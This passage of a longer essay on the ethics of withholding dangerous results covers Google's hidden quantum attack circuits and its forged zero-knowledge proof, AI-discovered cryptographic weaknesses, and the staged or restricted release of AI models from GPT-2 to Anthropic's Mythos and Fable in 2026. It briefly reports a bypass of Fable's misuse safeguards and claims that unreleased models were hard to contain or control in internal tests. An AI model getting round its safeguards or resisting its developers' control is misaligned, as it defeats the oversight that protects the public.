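Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption in use today. But replacing encryption takes years, so organisations have to decide when to start, partly by comparing today's hardware with estimates of what an attack would need. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* records how the estimates for a standard RSA key have fallen. In 2012 an attack seemed to need a billion physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2019 the estimate was 20 million, and Google later cut it to about a million. Physics World's *New findings shorten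 the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports estimates of 100,000 and then 10,000 in early 2026, though these assume different hardware.

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently. The American standards agency NIST has published standards for it.

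### What Google withheld

Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found the more efficient attack on elliptic curves around mid-2025. He had published similar improvements before and meant to publish this one. Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that this time people questioned whether he should. If quantum computers came soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their encryption in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders. Gidney put the chance of a dangerous machine within years at between 10% and 50%, and thought anyone working in security had to take 10% seriously.

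As a compromise, Babbush and colleagues published the computing resources the attack would need but withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations that carry it out. They estimated that the attack would take fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous figure. With half the calculation done in advance, a fast quantum computer could find a key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect one in progress.

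Google consulted the US government before publishing. Babbush and colleagues also cited the practice in computer security of delaying publication longer when a flaw is hard to fix. Flaws in elliptic-curve cryptography are hard to fix because it protects web traffic, passports and software updates as well as cryptocurrencies.

### What the proof certified

Without the circuits, readers would have had to take Google's word for the numbers. So the team published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that something exists without revealing it. The proof worked like this:

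1. Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, checks that it adds points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve correctly, and counts its qubits and operations.
2. The program generated 9,024 random test inputs from the circuit itself, so that Google couldn't pick easy ones.
3. Google ran the program inside software that produces a short certificate. Anyone can use the certificate to confirm that some circuit passed, but it doesn't show them the circuit.

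The tests were demanding. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all 9,024 only about once in 8,000 tries.

The proof covered one point addition, while the full attack uses 28. The computation required depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1. In the version with fewer gates, each addition takes at most 2.1 million, plus about 0.2 million to look up the point to add. Multiplying 2.3 million by 28 gives about 64 million, which is within the 70 million Google announced.

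The proof did not cover the headline figure of half a million physical qubits. The circuits need only 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits, but each logical qubit is a reliable unit made from hundreds of error-prone physical ones. The exact number per logical qubit depends on assumptions about future hardware, which experts could debate as usual.

### The forged proof

About two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof for an even better circuit that didn't exist. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company exploited two bugs in Google's checking program. By giving an operation an invalid code, the company could make the program carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let an operation use the same qubit as input and output, which erases the qubit. A real quantum circuit can't do that, because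 every step of this kind has to be reversible. The forged proof gave a count of zero Toffoli gates, and Google's software accepted it.

Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues revised the paper on 15 April. The bugs did not affect their scientific claims. But Trail of Bits fairly concluded that such a proof requires readers to trust compilers and programmers instead of quantum experts. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program with good instructions. It also pointed out that coordinated disclosure normally ends with the details becoming public, and that a proof does not replace publishing them.

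### Rediscovery in two months

André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, published his circuits on 1 June, with code that anyone could run. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports that they use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He said little about the ethics except that he was following the earlier practice of making such results fully reproducible.

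The step in adding points that takes the most computation is multiplying or dividing modulo a large prime. Schrottenloher used Euclid's algorithm for this, which is a series of simple steps such as halving and subtracting. A quantum circuit has to be able to run backwards, so it can't simply discard its intermediate results. His circuit keeps a compact record of which steps it took, then replays them on a second pair of numbers to get the answer. Splitting the work this way saves memory and operations. Google had described a closely related technique in October 2025, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm.

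By September, entries to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), an open challenge to find circuits that use fewer resources, had beaten both sets of figures. The table compares the results, although the counting rules differ slightly.

| Source | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per addition |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
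| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| *ECDSA.Fail* | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Two months of secrecy was much too short to be useful. Attackers can't use the circuits until they have a quantum computer, so the secret had to last until such a machine arrived or defenders had replaced their encryption. Google aims to finish replacing its encryption in 2029, at least 33 months after the announcement. If secrets are rediscovered at a constant rate, as in the model used earlier for software flaws, one that lasts a year on average has only about a 6% chance of lasting 33 months.

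### Gidney's case for publishing

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and wrote, "We should just publish openly." He hadn't expected the secret to last the year, partly because Google's earlier papers contained the main clue. Quantum circuits share components such as adders and multipliers, so a team that wants to hide an improvement to one circuit also has to hide its improvements to others.

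Gidney also gave three reasons why hiding a method behind a proof would fail in future. Announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and he thought it could multiply their number by a hundred in a field as small as quantum computing. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. His example was George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Finally, criminals and governments can learn from a proof whom to coerce. Gidney thought that publishing such a proof would be "idiotic" in a world that already had dangerous quantum computers.

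The timing gives some support to his first two reasons. Nobody published comparable circuits in the five months between the clue's appearance in print and Google's announcement, but Schrottenloher did within two months of the announcement. However, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that he had already co-written the paper with the lowest qubit count for the same problem, so the publicity hadn't drawn him to it. He might have produced the circuits anyway, though he knew from Google's figures what was possible and from its paper the overall structure of the attack.

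The hundredfold increase is a guess, and the point about coercion applies to anyone known to hold a valuable secret. All three of Gidney's reasons count much more against announcing a result while hiding the method than against saying nothing.

### Full openness or full silence

On the same day as Google's paper, a team from the start-up Oratomic and two Californian universities published an estimate that Shor's algorithm could run on as few as 10,000 qubits made from single atoms. They published in full. According to Ivezic, in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, they argued in their disclosure statement that withholding the results would slow the whole field, and that credible numbers were more useful to researchers and governments than speculation. They also had a commercial reason to publish, because the company's launch announcement, carried in The Quantum Insider's *Oratomic Launches to Build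 Utility-scale Quantum Computers* (2026), relied on the same research.

Marin Ivezic agrees with Gidney that openness is better, but he expects institutions to conclude the opposite. He thinks their lawyers and export-control officers will see that Google's secret came out because the company had announced a result, with exact numbers and a named team, and that a laboratory that publishes nothing gives rivals no such clues. He points out that American rules already require a licence to share some quantum technology with certain foreigners, even inside a US laboratory, and that GCHQ and IBM both kept important cryptographic discoveries secret for years.

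Ivezic also passes on a rumour that at least two companies are already withholding results. He says that he can't verify it and that his argument doesn't depend on it, so it shouldn't count as evidence. He founded Applied Quantum, a consulting firm that sells help with replacing encryption, and he advises clients to start replacing theirs now rather than wait for the papers. His business benefits if people believe him, though that doesn't make him wrong.

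His prediction is plausible for large companies but less so for the field as a whole. A company's lawyers have no say over Inria or the people who enter an open challenge, and both published circuits of the kind that Google had withheld. Companies that stayed silent would also no longer warn defenders how little time they might have, as Google's plan did. Ivezic adds that silence would help swindlers, who could claim to have broken a code and say that the proof was secret. He would demand a demonstration, such as factoring a public challenge number, which shows that an attack works without explaining how.

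### The comparison with 1940

In late 2025, before Google's announcement, Scott Aaronson warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that people who estimate the resources needed to break real encryption would at some point stop publishing, and that they might have stopped already. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had made a similar choice in March 1940. After estimating how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, they told the authorities and published nothing, although Frisch had written about fission in *Nature* a year earlier.

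Aaronson repeated the comparison when Google's paper came out, but reported that the cryptographers he most respected had pushed back strongly. By his account in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, they said they had decades of experience with this, "and the answer is that you publish". They added that if publication frightened people still using vulnerable systems, perhaps those people needed to be frightened. Aaronson doubted that Google's secret would last long.

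The cryptographers have the stronger argument, because a replacement for the threatened encryption exists, whereas there was no defence against an atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls could also reach everyone who needed their estimate by writing to one government. The people who need to replace their encryption include banks, browser makers, phone companies and anyone who owns bitcoin, and nobody could brief them all in private. The comparison also fails because Google withheld something different. Frisch and Peierls hid the amount of uranium needed because it showed that a bomb was practical, while Google published its equivalent number and hid the design.

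The replacement can't protect everything. Someone who records encrypted messages today could read them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both vulnerable and dormant, many of them because their owners have lost the keys and can't move them to safety. The situation for these coins is closer to that of nuclear physics in 1940, but secrecy would have had to last for many years to help.

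The argument also assumes that the replacement is sound. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems, the kind of mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, judged that the attack would need far more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already wildly impractical. It would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of the standards. The group recommended continuing the move to the standards, but also combining schemes based on different mathematics in case one fails.

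### Weaknesses found by AI

Later in 2026, AI companies had to make similar decisions about attacks that their models had helped to find. Google DeepMind announced two in November, both against old 1,024-bit RSA keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that one made forging signatures cheaper and the other made factoring keys cheaper, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. The company disclosed which keys were weak and how much the attacks cost. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that a forgery took four billion queries and that DeepMind had cut computing costs by a factor of 3.5. Users could protect themselves by switching to a longer key, so there was little reason to hide the danger.

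In July Anthropic had disclosed more about an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says that its paper on the attack included full technical details and working code. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that no systems in use depended on HAWK and that its designers withdrew it.

Anthropic and OpenAI were much more secretive about weaknesses in encryption that people were using. On 2 December American security agencies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it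 about what to disclose. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

Neither the companies nor the government named the affected systems, so people guessed. Speculation had started in late November, when an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a statement that CIRG hadn't published yet. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, describes how it grew until Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. CIRG's statement turned out to be about lattices, but the December announcements caused more alarm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, blames the lack of details. Google's proof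 had bugs, but unlike these announcements, it gave outsiders a way to check the company's claim.

Defenders may need the details less than they would for a software flaw, because the official advice is to move quickly to the post-quantum standards whichever system is weak. But without the details, they cannot judge which of their systems to replace first.

The secret may not last long, since Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently within months of each other, although they haven't said whether these were the same ones. Both companies argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and most other organisations will probably need longer.

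## Staged release of AI models, from GPT-2 to government orders in 2026

A trained AI model is useful to an attacker as soon as they get hold of it, whereas a quantum circuit is useless to them until somebody builds a machine to run it. AI developers have therefore argued more about releasing working systems than about publishing papers. In 2019 OpenAI decided for itself how to release GPT-2, a language model it was worried about. By June 2026 the US government was deciding who could use two of Anthropic's models.

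### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue an opening for several fairly coherent paragraphs. Even on familiar subjects, only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam. It quoted the sentence in its Charter about publishing less, and released only a paper, some code for generating text, and a much smaller version of the model.

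OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the full model. It hoped that fewer of them would do so at first, and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish. So it relied on premise 4, that withholding works, only in the sense that withholding would delay others.

OpenAI released the larger versions over the next nine months (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and a model with more of them usually writes better. The last column shows how credible people rated each version's text in a Cornell University survey.

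| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last doubling in GPT-2's size made its text barely more believable, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. By then other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

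Between releases, four research institutions studied the versions of GPT-2 that weren't yet public. One group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that further training could make the model produce several kinds of extremist propaganda. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Such accuracy matters because a detector that was wrong about 5% of genuine posts would wrongly flag 50,000 a day on a website that received a million.

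OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no code for doing so, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted it, which supports Craig Gidney's complaint that announcing a secret attracts attention to it.

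In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. This offers limited reassurance, because states and professional criminals don't make their plans on public forums, and the most capable version wasn't publicly available for most of the nine months.

### The replications and the charge of publicity-seeking

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, he kept it private.

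Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, made the opposite choice. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000. They argued that many people could do the same, and that defenders needed good models to detect the text such models generated. They had tried several times without success to reach OpenAI's researchers about technical details.

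One group out of more than five was enough to end the secrecy, as in the unilateralist's curse. But the curse also requires that publishing does harm, and nothing OpenAI found suggests that the Brown students did any.

Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. Others complained that they couldn't check the results. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later wrote that people working on AI policy had mostly welcomed the decision, even if this model wasn't especially risky.

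OpenAI got the attention, and outsiders can't know how much it wanted it. But it then spent nine months negotiating legal agreements, monitoring forums and paying for research that might have given it reason to stop, which is more work than a publicity stunt would need. The more serious criticism is that OpenAI was wrong about the danger, as Sam Altman now accepts.

### Access through a company's servers

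OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let approved users send it text and receive its answers over the internet. This also suited OpenAI because it wanted to charge for access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why this approach limits misuse better than publishing some of the information and withholding the rest.

A model is both information that people can copy and change and a tool that they can use. Access through a server lets people use the tool in certain ways without getting the information. Shevlane thinks that selective publication works badly for dual-use technology because any information sufficient for the good uses is also sufficient for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, so people couldn't use it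 unless they found a substitute online. Those who did could use it without restriction.

When people use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can require them to log in, refuse some requests, watch for misuse and block anyone who breaks the rules. It can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Premise 3, that people can recognise the danger point before publication, therefore matters less, because a developer that misses it can still correct the mistake.

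These controls last only until someone copies the parameters. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a server and planned to release the parameters later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked them after 12 days.

A developer that releases an open-weight model deliberately gives up control of it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered version. They can also weaken the safeguards unintentionally by retraining it on ordinary data. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

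Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models. Their recommendation carries some weight because Concordia AI, a safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

### The case for open weights

Server access lets a few companies decide who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane replies that a developer could hand these decisions to someone else, or a government could regulate them, but then users depend on that body instead. People who download an open-weight model don't need anyone's permission to keep using it.

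They can also do things that are seldom possible when the model runs on another company's server. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Speakers of languages that the big developers neglect can retrain it for themselves. Researchers can test the developer's claims and study the parameters, which some work on understanding and controlling AI requires. Security teams can adapt the model to their own systems without relying on a supplier.

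Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk, but they omit that the report limits this view to models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. Even for those models, whether the benefits outweigh the risk depends on how much risk the people deciding will accept.

The added risk is hard to measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call it the marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what people could already do with existing technology. If a model only repeats what a search engine would find, its marginal risk is small, even if its answers look alarming. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to measure the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that people who disagreed about the danger had often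 looked at different parts of the problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described the extra risk of open models as unclear, and estimated that they were 6 to 12 months behind closed ones.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but it can mislead over a series of them. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory problems in biology that are relevant to weapons. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and that open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Measured by marginal risk, its release added little. But any developer can say the same about a model slightly better than the last one. Ten releases that each raise the best available score by two points would together raise it by twenty, even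 though each adds little to what was already available.

Running the largest models takes expensive computers and some expertise, so Tse and colleagues think the extra danger from these models comes mainly from well-funded attackers. As computing gets cheaper, more attackers can afford to run them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger in April 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019, when OpenAI was mostly speculating about what people might do with GPT-2. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for tight security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.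 Anthropic could point to flaws that the software's maintainers had since fixed.

For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the flaw's details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that the company had them in April. Google's zero-knowledge proof was more informative because it showed that a secret circuit passed a test, while a hash only shows that somebody wrote something down.

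Anthropic decided who would get the model. The launch partners were eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated another $4 million to open-source security groups. It was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was reasonable and titled his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

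On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The first partners had already found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

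The forecast was, if anything, too slow. By the end of June, OpenAI had a model that it released only to selected partners. About two months after the forecast, Z.AI released GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own comparison. One test can't establish that two models are equal, and a handful of companies may not count as "many". Still, anyone with suitable computers could download something close to the restricted Mythos Preview well before the six months were up.

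Defenders therefore had a head start of about four months, which is useful but less time than some large organisations need to install a patch.

### June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical one in late May. Under the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for releasing models that are very good at hacking. It would work in roughly this way:

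1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to any other trusted partner.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse to check reported software flaws and coordinate patches. This was sensible because fixing flaws had become slower than finding them.

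The president added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence for developing or releasing AI models. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, still expected companies to feel some pressure to take part, because a company that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner for other companies' models. But the lawyers considered the American approach light compared with the European Union's, which puts binding duties on developers.

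A week later, on 9 June according to the unofficial website mythos.one, Anthropic released its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two had the same underlying abilities. Everyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse for hacking and other purposes. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) confirms that Anthropic limited it to Glasswing partners.

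This release looked abrupt because Anthropic had written on 2 June that general release of such abilities would need "highly robust safeguards" that it, and as far as it knew every other developer, had "yet to develop". It later said that the US and British governments and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that no one had found a method that defeated them broadly. Most of that testing must have been over by 2 June, so it's hard to see what changed within the week.

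On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before it let any foreigner use either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign customers from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody that evening. Its other models stayed available.

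The shutdown illustrated Shevlane's point about servers. A government worried about a model could have it withdrawn from hundreds of millions of people in a few hours, which nobody could have done with GLM 5.3.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that the letter covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government was now relying for protection on choosing who could use it.

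On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited a new model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks, while it worked with officials on the voluntary framework.

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

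| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | Everyone |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 American institutions | No customers |
| 1 July | Access returning to approved users | Access returning to everyone |

### Two accounts of the shutdown

Mayer Brown, drawing on press reports, traces the first letter to a warning from an American company, which told senior officials that researchers could get round Fable's safeguards and reach the model's full hacking abilities. A senior official cited in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed Anthropic's handling of the problem, saying it had damaged the government's trust.

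Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said officials had given it only spoken evidence of one narrow way around the model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic had seen, this method turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic didn't believe any company could make perfect safeguards. It had tried to ensure that any way around its own was narrow or took a great deal of effort to find, and it monitored use so that it could stop people who got past them. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model, no leading company could release anything.

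Anthropic's argument is strong if it described the bypass accurately, but outsiders had little evidence to check that. The government hadn't published its letter, the official was anonymous, and Anthropic had a financial incentive to call the problem small because it had just filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to stop a dangerous release, but it wanted Congress to set up a fair and open process for using that power.

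Some people thought the export letter was really meant to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge in California found that decision retaliatory, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, but a divided appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security reasons, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling was about the export letter. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the letter was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security.

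*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Ball and a less sympathetic critic, the security researcher Peter Girnus. Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its product was, because "eventually a government takes you at your word". That is a little unfair to a company that was trying to warn people, but a developer that explains why it is restricting a model does give officials a reason to restrict it further.

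### The legal basis

Commerce cited two powers in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Officials often use private letters like this to stop sales of computer chips to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world.

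Lawyers at Mayer Brown doubted that either power extended that far. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and it defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The Commerce Department hadn't identified that other item. An earlier rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, applied to a model's parameters, not to the model itself.

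Anthropic's foreign customers never received the parameters. They sent requests to a server and got answers back. The Commerce Department had said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

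The worry about foreign spies was better founded, and Mayer Brown accepted that some public facts supported it. But a rule about military intelligence in a few countries is a strange reason to cut off customers in Canada or Britain.

The president's statement on 2 June that he was not creating a compulsory licence didn't help Anthropic, because it applied only to that part of his order and did not limit the department's other powers. A company could therefore read the order, conclude that it would not need a licence, and be told to get one ten days later.

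One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American firm with developers in Canada, asked a judge to cancel the directive, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reported the suit on 24 June. Commerce lifted the controls six days later, so there was little left for a judge to cancel. The government had also ended the practical dispute in the *Progressive* case and the Dutch bird flu case before the courts could decide how far its powers extended.

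### Release practice by December 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, but OpenAI's restricted release in June had already followed its outline. On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".

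In December the White House set dates for carrying it out. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps cover how companies manage their models but don't settle when a government may stop a release, which was disputed in June.

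Anthropic continued to release its model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) described them as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Anthropic said that Glasswing's existing members would move into one of these. Restricted access is becoming a regular service open to applications, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

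A developer of open-weight models can't sort its users in this way, so it has to change the model itself. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at programming can evidently work out much of what the missing material would have taught it. Because the model's parameters became public on 4 November, users can also retrain it and perhaps recover some of the lost skill.

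The June shutdown had given customers outside the United States another reason to want open weights. A Canadian firm that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of an American security decision, whereas a model downloaded to the firm's own computers would have kept working.

By late November some of the most capable models had no outside users. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, though some insiders thought the problem could be fixed. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make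 it safe.

Anthropic is right about that, and it marks a change from GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI worried about what strangers would do with its model, and withholding it addressed that worry directly. If a company can't reliably control a model on its own computers, restricting outside access removes only part of the danger, and also keeps out researchers who might notice what the company has missed.

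## Who ended up deciding, and at what moment

In April 2026 Anthropic decided who could use its most capable model, and by the middle of June the US government was making that kind of decision for it. Control over dangerous results has often shifted in this way. Premise 5 of the tightening argument requires a fit decision-maker, someone who has the authority to withhold a result and will release it once the reason for withholding it no longer applies. The table shows who came closest to filling that role in eight episodes.

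| Episode | Who first proposed restraint | Who made the binding decision | Power used | What triggered it | What ended or loosened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Leo Szilard | Frédéric Joliot's group, which refused | Its own freedom to publish | Signs that fission releases neutrons | Paris published, then New York |
| Fission, 1940–46 | Szilard, then Gregory Breit | Journal editors, advised by Breit's committee | Control of journals | War in Europe | The war ended and the *Physical Review* printed the papers |
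| Atomic energy, from 1946 | Physicists, then the Army | Congress | Law | Hiroshima and Soviet spying | Companies and President Eisenhower wanted to share reactor data |
| Cryptography, 1977–2000 | The NSA | The State Department, later Commerce | Export licences | Academics published strong encryption | Business pressure and foreign competition |
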